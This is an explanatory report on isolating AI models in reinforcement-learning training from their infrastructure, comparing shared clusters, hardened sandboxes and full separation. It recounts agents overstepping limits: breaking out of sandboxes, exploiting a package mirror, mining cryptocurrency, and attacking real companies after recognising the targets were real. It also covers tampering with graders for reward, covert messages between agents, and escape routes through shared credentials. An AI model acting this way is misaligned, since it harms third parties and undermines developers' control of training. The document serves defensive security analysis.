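# When the risk of attack by a model in training justifies isolating it from its training infrastructure

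## How reinforcement learning shares machines, and what a model could reach

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use this method after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and rely on it heavily to teach mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. When a model is trained to program, it opens files, runs commands, installs packages and runs tests on real computers, which often belong to the same cluster as the machines that hold and update the model.

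Using one cluster for everything is cheap and convenient, but it puts unreviewed code a few network hops from the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the program that scores the model, and the access keys of the system that trains it. Whether a developer should pay for stronger separation depends partly on how good the model is at breaking out and on what it shares with the rest of the system. "Sharing" can mean any of three arrangements, which are easily confused but largely unrelated.

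### One training step, from task to new weights

The policy is the language model being trained, in its role of choosing actions. A rollout is one attempt by the policy at one task, including all the text it generates, the commands it issues and the results returned.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon runs rollouts for coding agents. Each task consists of a bug report, a code repository fixed at a particular version, a set of tests, and a task image, which is a packaged file system with the software the task needs. A server loaded with the current weights generates the policy's output. When that output contains a request to run a command, an ordinary program called the agent worker passes the command to a sandbox (the confined environment reserved for this rollout) and returns the result to the policy as text, and the policy generates again. Files and background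 processes in the sandbox persist between commands. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system in use at Alibaba, reports that tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, take 30 to 50 such turns.

When the policy stops, Amazon's trainer extracts the policy's changes as a patch, opens a second sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the official tests. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The second sandbox matters because a policy with full control of a machine for forty turns could have left anything on it.

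Next comes the gradient update, the step that changes the weights according to the rewards. Both Amazon's runs and the experiments of Gao and colleagues use an algorithm named group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In its usual form it gives the same task to a group of rollouts and computes for each one

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

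The update then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The formula does not depend on how a rollout obtained its reward.

Finally, the new weights go back to the machines that generate text. In Gao and colleagues' system, the scheduler stops admitting generation requests, the generating machines load the new weights, and generation resumes while the trainer works through the next batch. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets generating machines fetch the weights themselves, so that a machine rented at short notice can join in the middle of a step. When generation and updates run on different machines, a complete copy of the model crosses a network repeatedly during training.

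All this happens at too large a scale for people to watch. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks.

### Where generated text becomes running code

A language model outputs numbers that stand for fragments of text. Even if it wrote a flawless attack on the server that hosts it, nothing would happen unless another program executed that text.

What the policy could reach therefore depends on the type of task. In mathematics training without tools, the policy writes a solution and a short rule compares the final answer with a stored one. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such rule-based rewards as common wherever a task has explicit criteria of correctness. The exposed part is then the software that handles the text, such as the parser that extracts the answer or a second language model used as a judge, which the policy may learn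 to fool. A bug in the parser could in principle let text do more than it should, but this gives the policy much less opportunity than a command line would.

Training on coding involves executing what the policy writes even if the policy has no tools, because the grader has to run the submitted program to score it. Some mathematics training does too. One of the mathematics environments that Gao and colleagues use includes tool calls, and at Amazon the mathematics rollouts, like the Python ones, opened and closed code-execution sessions. The label on a training run is therefore not enough to go on, and an assessment has to check whether any tool or grader executes what the policy writes, and on which machine.

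Training over many turns gives a model even more opportunity to attack. A program submitted for grading typically runs once and yields a score, while an agent with a command line sees the output of each command and can use it to choose the next, as human intruders do.

### Containers, microVMs and network rules

Most sandboxes are containers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes isolation with Docker, a type of container software, as the most common way to run agents' code. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

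How much a container is worth as a wall depends on whom one asks. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) treats containers as ensuring isolation from the host. The people who operate sandboxes by the hundred thousand are more guarded. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, an account of the platform behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's training, name the shared kernel as the main limitation of containers. They offer four sandbox types and leave the choice to the training team:

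| Sandbox type at DeepSeek | What it is | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | a short job in a container that other jobs reuse; the weakest isolation | programming puzzles, code for GPUs |
| Container | its own file system, a kernel in common with its neighbours | software engineering, general tool use |
| MicroVM | a small virtual machine with its own kernel | security tasks, computer use |
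| Full virtual machine | a complete operating system | Android, graphical programs |

One type of sandbox can run inside another. DeepSeek runs its containers inside ordinary virtual machines, so a process that escapes its container should land among other containers, with the virtual machine still separating it from the physical host. Amazon's coding sandboxes have no comparable layer of their own. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that model-written code in these sandboxes runs as the root user on a kernel shared with other workloads, with no filter on system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel), and they claim no protection against a malicious neighbour. Using microVMs would have required either bare-metal servers or virtual machines inside virtual machines.

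A sandbox also needs network egress control, the rules on which outside addresses it may contact, because protecting the kernel does not restrict network traffic. Amazon's default for coding tasks blocks all outgoing traffic except replies to incoming requests. DeepSeek gives every sandbox a list of permitted addresses, so a task can be allowed to reach the public index of Python packages but not the JavaScript one. The policy often has root access inside its sandbox, so the rules have to be enforced where that access doesn't extend. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, puts them in a privileged companion process outside the agent's control.

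The sandboxes are managed by a control plane, the services that schedule jobs, hold credentials and configure the cluster. Amazon's system runs on Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager whose central component, the API server, accepts or refuses every request to create or delete something. An intruder with full rights over the control plane could create a sandbox without network rules or start a program on a training machine, so the security of any single container would hardly matter. Amazon therefore gives the sandboxes no Kubernetes credential. The account that creates them can make and delete sandboxes within its own area but can't write network policies.

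### Processors, hosts and services

Engineers who write about colocation mostly mean sharing processors. Generating rollouts and computing gradient updates both need GPUs, and in the simplest scheme each has to wait for the other. Under colocation, the two take turns on the same GPUs, and the data of whichever is inactive waits in main memory. Under disaggregation, each has its own pool of GPUs. Zhong and colleagues recount how developers moved between the two. Early frameworks used separate pools so that they could reuse existing software. Developers then turned to colocation because separate pools left GPUs idle. As runs grew, colocation became a constraint too, because memory bandwidth limits generation while arithmetic speed limits updates, and the same hardware in the same amounts can't be the best choice for both. Wu and colleagues use a hybrid, running both jobs on reserved machines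 and sending part of the generation to cheap machines that the cloud provider may take back at any moment. *Let It Flow* (2025), which reports the training of an open coding agent named ROME, describes GPUs that switch from generation to updates and back within a single step.

Zhong and colleagues argue for separate pools on grounds of flexibility and scale, not security. There is reason to expect little security benefit from the split, because a generator has to hold the full weights whether or not it also computes updates. Colocation also puts the training code and the internal state of the optimizer (the algorithm that applies the updates) on the same machine, and most likely gives that machine permission to write checkpoints, the saved copies of the model.

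Sandboxes can share hosts or a cluster with training whether or not generation and updates share GPUs. Amazon's sandboxes run on the training cluster's own CPU machines and share its API server, name service and internal network. Yet most of the runs that Yan and colleagues report use eight GPUs for updates and another eight for generation, so they are disaggregated by the engineers' definition. Gao and colleagues mention two systems with the opposite combination, AWorld and DeepSWE, which colocate generation and updates on the same GPUs but send the sandboxes to Kubernetes.

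DeepSeek separates training from sandboxes more strictly. Its training code runs on trusted GPU servers and its sandboxes run on other machines, with the network between them closed except for one gateway. Before version 4.1 of the company's model, the agent loop, which relays messages between the policy and the sandbox, ran inside the GPU training job. DeepSeek recently moved it to the sandbox platform because long rollouts lost their agent loop when the scheduler took the GPUs away for another job.

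Many workloads also reach the same services, whichever machines they run on. One such service is a package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries that lets sandboxes install what they need without contacting the internet. Others are log stores, metrics collectors, login services and file systems. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face describes one container service for both training and evaluation, an internal package mirror behind it, and a single mirror credential shared by many workloads. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, among other things.

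Disaggregated systems share some services because their separate pools of machines have to work together. The system of Gao and colleagues is among the most disaggregated, with different GPU types for different jobs, CPU clusters for the sandboxes and an outside platform for rewards. Its pools still depend on a common metadata database, distributed storage, the network that links them, and a store from which generators fetch each new set of weights. At DeepSeek, sandbox images sit on the same distributed file system that serves training. Whether code in a sandbox can reach any of these shared services depends on network rules and credentials, not on the number of GPU pools.

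### What an attack from inside a rollout could reach

Reward code and stored answers come first, because the training process itself rewards the model for reaching them. If all eight rollouts on a task fail because it is too hard, every reward is 0, no rollout has an advantage over another, and the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the eight instead tampers with the grader and gets a reward of 1, the mean rises to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The tampering rollout gets an advantage of roughly +2.65, and the seven honest failures get −0.38 each. The update then reinforces only tampering, and because it changes the weights, the effect remains after the sandbox is gone.

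Stolen answers corrupt the signal in a way that is harder to notice, since the resulting patch works. Designers know about both problems. *LEGO-RL* hides the repository's history while the agent works, because the history may already contain the fix. Huang and colleagues strip leftovers from their environments before use, and Amazon's trainer discards changes to test-configuration files, after an earlier agent used one to bypass the tests. Tampering can also come from outside the rollout being graded. In a check on Amazon's live cluster, an unrelated workload could run commands inside sandboxes that blocked outgoing traffic but accepted incoming connections. Yan and colleagues note that such access to a grading sandbox could change the reward, and they have since protected each sandbox with a secret token.

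Grading is a little noisy even without tampering, which would make a forged result harder to detect. Amazon graded 500 supposedly correct reference patches, and the verdicts on 15 of them varied with conditions in the grading sandbox.

Code that controls a single sandbox can use a credential to act on other systems as an authorized user, and the logs will show what looks like an ordinary login. If many workloads share the credential, it is also hard to tell which of them used it.

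Checkpoints contain the model's weights, so access to them can allow both sabotage and theft. An attacker who can write to a checkpoint can destroy weeks of work or, worse, alter the model in a way that every later stage of training inherits. If an attacker can read the weights and send them out, nobody can recall the copy, and whoever has it can run it without the safeguards.

A model could also steal processor time, which costs money and slows the run. *Let It Flow* reports that ROME diverted training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. A model that can start programs of its own choice on GPUs also has resources that nobody gave it and that may be unmonitored.

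Internet access makes most of the other items worse. It lets a model send copied weights out and look up published answers, and it exposes third parties who never agreed to take part in the training run.

### What counts as a policy-initiated attack

A policy-initiated attack is a model's attempt, without human instruction, to get past a technical boundary of its environment. An attempt counts whether or not it involves malice or awareness. The behaviour in *Let It Flow* fits this definition because it arose "without any explicit instruction" and reached beyond the intended sandbox.

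Reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, partly overlaps with attack. A policy that hard-codes the expected outputs of the tests it can see is reward hacking but not attacking anything. If it bypasses a file permission to read the answers, it is doing both. Mining cryptocurrency through a forbidden network connection is an attack but not reward hacking, because the task doesn't reward it.

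Accidents fall outside the definition, though they can do similar damage. One of DeepSeek's agents crashed a kernel with an ordinary text search that happened to read the wrong system file. The definition also excludes a model that breaks into a practice target because it was instructed to in a cybersecurity test, but if the model then breaks out of the test environment, it is acting on its own initiative. Cases are harder to classify when developers assumed a boundary but never enforced it. An agent that uses a password it was given to leave messages for other agents on a package mirror has violated the developers' expectations, but it is less clear whether it has breached a barrier.

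### A layout in which separate processors change nothing

A hypothetical small installation has four machines on one network: a GPU machine that alternates between generating outputs and updating the model, a host for the sandboxes, a package mirror, and a storage server that holds the checkpoints. The sandboxes need a credential to install packages, and to save trouble the administrator has made the storage server accept the same one.

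Code in a sandbox can now use its package credential to open the checkpoints. The route runs from the sandbox across the network to the storage server, without passing through the GPU machine. If the developer bought a second GPU machine and moved the updates there, the route would still be open.

| Layout | Generation and updates | Network and credentials | Route from sandbox to checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
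| A | same GPU machine | one network, one credential | open |
| B | separate GPU machines | one network, one credential | open, by the same route |
| C | same GPU machine | sandboxes can contact only the mirror, with a credential that works nowhere else | closed, unless the mirror or the sandbox host falls |

Layout B costs more than A and does not change the route. It does help against a different attack, through the text-generating server, because that machine no longer holds the training code or has permission to write checkpoints. But two machines now hold the weights, which cross the network at every step.

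Layout C keeps generation and updates together and still closes the direct route, but it depends heavily on the mirror being secure. If a flaw lets a sandbox take control of the mirror, the sandbox can reach the storage server or the internet whenever the mirror can. DeepSeek's design similarly depends on the security of a single gateway between sandboxes and training.

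## The case for sharing: the model is too weak, or the fault lies in configuration

In that small installation, a network rule and a narrower credential closed the route to the checkpoints, while a second GPU machine did not. The case for sharing, which generalizes from such examples, is that ordinary sandboxes and careful administration are enough for most training runs. Its strongest version has four premises.

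1. Most policies cannot find and combine the flaws they would need to leave a properly configured sandbox.
2. Many training runs give the policy no tools, so nothing carries out what it writes.
3. Attempts to break out are noisy, and staff can stop the run before it reaches anything valuable.
4. Separation takes money and engineering time away from research and from other safeguards, some of which may reduce the risk more.

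If these premises hold, most developers should keep sharing machines and services, and focus on configuring and monitoring them well. How much each premise matters depends on the run. When a model trains on mathematics without tools, the case for sharing rests almost entirely on that lack of tools. For a coding agent, it rests on the model being weak and its attempts being easy to detect, and the burden of separation is a deciding factor only if the remaining risk is already small.

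### Who argues this, and who only practises it

Few people, if any, defend all four premises in print, but many more developers act as if they were true. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that much open-source software for agents relies on standard Docker containers, for performance and compatibility. This default is weak evidence of what developers believe about risk, since a programmer who accepts it may never have considered whether the model could break out. Amazon's engineers do acknowledge the limits of their containers, and DeepSeek applies a graded version of the argument, offering stronger sandboxes for riskier tasks.

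OpenAI comes closest to giving a reason. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI writes that its earlier controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Some workloads needed web pages or software packages, so the environment supplied them through intermediary services, with stricter rules for some workloads than for others. Matching protection to the attacker's estimated capability is reasonable, but in this case the estimate was too low. OpenAI also wrote this account after the breach, when it had an interest in making its earlier choices look considered. It has since abandoned that position for its research container service, where after the incident it required a microVM for every workload and at first denied all of them outbound network access.

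Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly argues, about finished products, that as agents take on the work of a person or a team, the loss from not deploying them grows until it outweighs the risk, as long as the products can be made safe. Applying this argument to training takes an extra step, because a developer knows less about a model whose weights are still changing.

### Too weak on average, or in the best of millions of attempts?

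Marchand and colleagues tested models on 18 container-escape tasks with known flaws planted in them. A small Claude model and an open-weight model from OpenAI succeeded in fewer than a fifth of their attempts. At first no model solved the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview, released within two months, solved every task at least once.

Supporters of sharing can fairly cite low scores as evidence, because a policy that cannot write a working attack on a kernel will still fail on its millionth try. But a low average can also hide reliable success at a few easy tasks, which is roughly what the benchmark found. Smaller models often kept up with larger ones on the simplest misconfigurations and fell behind when an escape took several steps. The claim that policies are too weak therefore depends heavily on the sandbox being properly configured, since a weak policy is safe only in a sandbox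 without simple mistakes.

The average is even less useful at scale. At Amazon's volume of sandboxes, a break-out with a one-in-a-million chance per sandbox would happen about three times in two weeks. A developer needs to know whether the chance is zero or just small, which is hard to establish by testing. Marchand and colleagues themselves warn that seeing no successful break-outs within a given limit on generated text does not rule out a vulnerability.

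Training can also make a rare success common if breaking out earns reward. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased during part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. A capability test done at the start of a run may therefore be out of date by the end.

The premise is most convincing for small models well below the frontier, if the developer repeats the test as training proceeds. It is much less convincing as a general claim about "most policies", because the few exceptions are the ones developers spend the most to train.

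### Runs without tools still have neighbours

OpenAI intended some of its workloads to run without tools or internet access. If no grader executes the policy's output either, the policy poses no threat to the systems around it, though it may still be at risk from them.

If a mathematics run shares storage and login services with a coding agent, the mathematics model's checkpoints are exposed to the coding agent. The lack of tools therefore justifies sharing only among runs that all lack them. A developer who relies on this argument would keep runs whose output is executed on a different network from the rest. That is already a mild form of separation, though probably a cheap one.

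### Noise helps only if someone acts on it

There is decent evidence that attempts to break out are easy to notice. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models a much larger budget, the models often crashed the sandboxes they were attacking. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31 failures, typically early in the attempt. At OpenAI, heavy traffic from the agents eventually took down the internal package mirror. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity exercise and contained the activity within roughly an hour.

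In the same cases, noise went unheeded for days or weeks. The institute's evaluation had started three days before anyone noticed. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents posting messages on the mirror and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) tries to judge the dispute and points out that the team acted only when the mirror crashed in early July.

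Stopping a run prevents further damage but does not recover weights that have already been copied, so the response has to be fast. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An alarm that takes days to produce a decision would not protect a checkpoint from an intruder that fast. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the event, when it knew what to look for.

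### Whether other safeguards would do more

Some alternatives to separation look cheap. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. It found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the ChatGPT product's surrounding software and standing instructions. If changes to software and instructions can achieve this, buying separate hardware looks like a poor use of money.

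There are two reasons for caution. A hundredfold drop still leaves many cases if the behaviour was common and the rollouts number in the millions. And OpenAI measured how a trained model responds to instructions, which is weak evidence about whether the same instructions would keep working throughout a training run that rewards the model for breaking them.

The premise also counts only the research lost to separation, but incidents disrupt research too. After the incident, OpenAI halted all training and inference on the research model and its derivatives, and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. The research lost to separation has to be compared with the research an incident would disrupt, weighted by how likely the incident is.

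### A bad sandbox proves little about good ones

People who blame configuration accept that models have escaped but deny that this reveals much about sandboxes in general. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells sandboxes, argues that poorly built ones are easy to leave and that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has no such product to sell. He told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals".

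The Coder article uses a public taxonomy to try to make "properly configured" precise. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, including isolation of the running code, the network and credentials, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing enforces the boundary. A 2 means software enforces it, but an operator could reconfigure that software. A 4 means the protected resource is absent from the sandbox, as when there is no network device. The chief executive gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 and its handling of credentials a 0 or 1. He concedes that too little information is public to score most of the environment.

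On this scale, a developer who aimed for a 4 on every layer would stop giving sandboxes shared credentials, open networks and probably a shared kernel. Generation and gradient updates could still take turns on the same GPUs, but little else about the usual shared cluster would stay the same. The configuration argument is therefore a good reason not to buy separate GPU pools in response to a bad network rule, but it doesn't justify the defaults that most open-source tools ship with.

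### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The clearest cases of a configuration fault come from Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found six runs, making up three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

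All six involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it actually had internet access, and no barrier was in place to block it.

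In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package index, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

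Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). The details mostly support this description. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. The same fault at Irregular also gave OpenAI's models internet access, and one of them attacked a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise.

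The incidents are a problem for the rest of the case for sharing. The earliest dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until the July review, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, too rarely to show up in an average. The models needed no advanced skill, so a weaker policy might have done much the same.

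Whether errors like this count against colocation depends on what they expose. Large clusters probably always contain some. OpenAI says that gaps often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so a cluster that passes an audit may fail one a month later. But separate installations contain errors too. Anthropic ran these evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and the mistake still happened. The dedicated infrastructure reduced the damage Anthropic suffered, but outsiders were still harmed. Configuration errors are therefore a reason to keep valuable things off the machines and services that a sandbox can reach, regardless of which GPUs do the training.

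### Previously unknown flaws as well as errors

Careful configuration would not have removed every weakness that OpenAI's agents used. They exploited previously unknown flaws in the package mirror, for which no patch existed. They also benefited from ordinary errors. Green lists both the chain of unknown flaws and a Linux kernel that OpenAI left unpatched for weeks after its flaw became public. The columnist Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, argues more generally that a sandbox is itself software and contains bugs, which models are getting better at finding. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout similarly says that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths, which a persistent agent may find.

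Those who blame configuration can answer that an unknown flaw in a service is dangerous only to the extent that a sandbox can reach the service, and that OpenAI chose to let many workloads reach one mirror with one credential. An experiment by the security company Trail of Bits gives some support to each side. In its *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an OpenAI model escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, the last time through unknown flaws in freshly updated software. According to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the agent froze Firecracker, a microVM designed to expose as little as possible to attack, but could not escape from it.

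Bad configuration almost completely explains Anthropic's cases but only partly explains OpenAI's. It also increasingly looks as if proper configuration requires hardening and almost no network access, which is much of what advocates of separation want.

### Findings that would defeat the case

The most direct refutation would be a policy in training that, without instruction, escaped a patched and hardened sandbox and reached the training infrastructure. The Trail of Bits result falls short of this because the researcher told the agent to escape and, as CyberInsider reports, let it download software and do research. The claim that the model is too weak would also fail for a given policy if its developer tested it throughout a run and found that escapes succeeded at a small rate that rose with training, however low the policy's average score.

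Audits could defeat the configuration argument. If well-staffed developers kept finding open routes in clusters they had tried hard to close, almost no existing cluster would count as "properly configured". The claim about noise could be tested similarly, by having testers play the intruder and counting how often staff stop them before they reach a decoy checkpoint. Finally, if separation slowed a run or raised its cost by only a few per cent, sharing would free little money for anything else, and a developer would struggle to justify even a small risk to its weights.

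## The case for separating: hardened walls on shared machines, or separate machines with no way out

People who reject the case for sharing disagree about the alternative. The moderate proposal is to keep rollouts on shared hardware behind several stronger software barriers. The stronger proposal is to move the model's code to machines that have no part in training and no route to the internet. Both rest on the same argument about how a training run affects a model and how a breach affects the run.

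### Isolation for the model at the end of the run

Reinforcement learning is meant to make the policy more capable, so a sandbox that a developer tests in the first week has to contain a more capable attacker by the end of the run. Suppose a run uses 3.1 million sandboxes, as Amazon's service did in two weeks, and the chance of an escape starts at one in ten million per rollout. At a constant rate, the developer would expect about 0.3 escapes. If the rate doubled with each tenth of the run, the expected number would be about 32, with half of them in the final tenth. These rates are invented, but any risk that grows this way is concentrated near the end of the run.

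Newer models can differ from older ones in persistence as well as skill. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its previous models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A developer who had set the isolation by watching the older models would have had little warning of this change. Since many policies run on a shared cluster, the isolation has to suit the strongest of them.

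A breach can also corrupt training itself, since the next gradient update reinforces any intrusion that earned reward. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to write into the environment that held the original, copied the library into its submission and earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

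The history of the package mirror suggests that what a model learns from an intrusion can outlast repairs to the infrastructure. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable paths. On 8 July, agents running the internal research model found a different way to leave each other messages on a mirror. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when the first message board existed. OpenAI believes the training reinforced such improvised communication, which likely made the idea more obvious to the model later.

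A rebuild may therefore come too late, because it produces clean machines but leaves the old weights as they were. OpenAI had to deal with the weights separately, by moving the checkpoints to restricted storage and deleting the copies from their original locations. Finding all the checkpoints took time. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every workload of that model family, then found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July.

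The argument about corruption, however, is weaker support for separate machines than it may seem. The agent that copied the library earned its reward because it could reach the original from its sandbox. A separate cluster would not have prevented this if the developer had moved the original there too. The example instead supports keeping graders and stored answers out of the policy's reach, whichever machines they run on.

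### OpenAI's August plan for hardened sharing

OpenAI proposed a moderate approach in its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. It assumes that an attacker may compromise any workload, service or machine, possibly through an unknown flaw, and tries to stop one such failure from leading to another. High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent layers of network controls limit what that code can contact, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.

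The second layer matters once code has taken over the machine that enforces the first. OpenAI had seen a similar case on 9 July, when an agent gained root access to the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. The outbound controls blocked the direct attempt, but the agent got out through the package mirror.

The plan therefore treats shared services as part of the security boundary. OpenAI commits to isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk workloads can still reach, and to preventing a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI had already removed the package mirror from its research container service in July.

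OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a week before the technical report, extends the requirement for stronger sandboxes to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. This seems to cover the parsers and graders of runs that have no tools. The post bases protection on the model as well as the task, and applies its strictest rules to all cyber-related work and to every workload involving Astra, which OpenAI had judged might have a critical level of cyber capability.

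Under the August plan, high-risk workloads could get web pages only from a service that supplies stored copies, but OpenAI could still let other research workloads fetch live pages through that service, case by case. The plan did not require separate physical machines, which is much of its appeal to a developer, because hardware can stay pooled and researchers can keep most of their working habits.

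### Separate machines and one-way transfer

The stronger option removes connections that the moderate option guards. The model's code runs on hosts, or a whole cluster, that do nothing else. Those hosts have no live internet access, and results leave over a one-way link. The strictest form of this link is a data diode, such as an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The research organization RAND (2024) also puts advanced network isolation at the top of its scale of protection for model weights.

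One-way transfer is awkward for reinforcement learning because a rollout goes back and forth between the generator and the sandbox, perhaps fifty times in one task. No one-way link can run between the two, so the developer has to decide which side of the boundary the generator belongs on.

If the generator stays on the training side, text has to cross the boundary in both directions through a gateway. DeepSeek's layout is close to this. If the generator runs alongside the sandboxes instead, new weights can enter over one link and transcripts and scores can leave over another, with both links one-way. This puts the full model closer to the untrusted code, but the transcript link is the only way out.

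That link could have too little bandwidth for stealing a large model quickly. Amazon's service created about 2.6 sandboxes a second. If each produced 200 kilobytes of text, the link would carry about half a megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 23 days, even if the stolen data replaced every honest transcript, and someone should notice the missing transcripts.

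Forging a reward doesn't take the bandwidth that stealing the weights does, because a false "tests passed" message is as small as a true one. One-way transfer therefore protects the weights from theft much better than it protects the training signal from tampering. To protect the signal, the developer would have to grade each patch on other machines that the policy never had access to. Those machines would also run the patch, so they need to be isolated from training too.

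Critics of full separation mostly object to its effect on how people work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that isolation is also difficult because training draws on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

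Adler's objection applies most strongly to disconnecting a whole data centre. A developer can isolate only the hosts that run the model's code and leave researchers connected to everything else. The engineer's point is harder to avoid, because someone has to move each new or changed environment into the isolated area and could make a mistake each time.

The disagreement is also partly about terminology. OpenAI's older post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible network isolation that lets AI systems work offline. The complaint is fair, because a cluster with no internet connection may still have links to a login service or an administrator's laptop, and a developer who announces an air gap has not said which of these remain.

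### Frontier training goes offline

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened containment for training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to the accompanying statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI has removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. The company replaced it with an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

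*OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes the layers of protection around this collection. On Linux, a restricted container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine, much like DeepSeek's setup. OpenAI designed the firewalls and access permissions around the physical servers to hold even if a model completely controls a server. Agents may share resources only when their task permits it.

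According to OpenAI's statement, the offline world already existed on 20 September, when a model found a way out of it through a misconfigured name service. Giving the model saved pages had not, on its own, kept it off the internet. The pause came afterwards, as did the exercises in which OpenAI's own agents attacked the training environment. Lowyat.NET's article instead presents the offline approach as a result of those exercises.

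The facility as a whole was not fully offline in October either, because OpenAI had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since applied patches and tightened the network rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network and cloud perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. The October account does not support that claim unless OpenAI has since removed the remaining links.

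The October design thus adds one part of the stronger answer, the ban on live internet, to what is otherwise hardened sharing.

| | August plan | October design | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model's code runs | virtual machines, for high-risk code | containers inside virtual machines | hosts or a cluster that do nothing else |
| Web content | stored copies; live pages case by case for other workloads | stored copies only | stored copies that staff bring in |
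| Other outside connections | a short list of approved destinations | metrics, logging and authentication | none, or one-way links |
| Defence if a server falls | a second network layer in the cluster | firewalls and permissions around the servers | no direct route to training or the internet |

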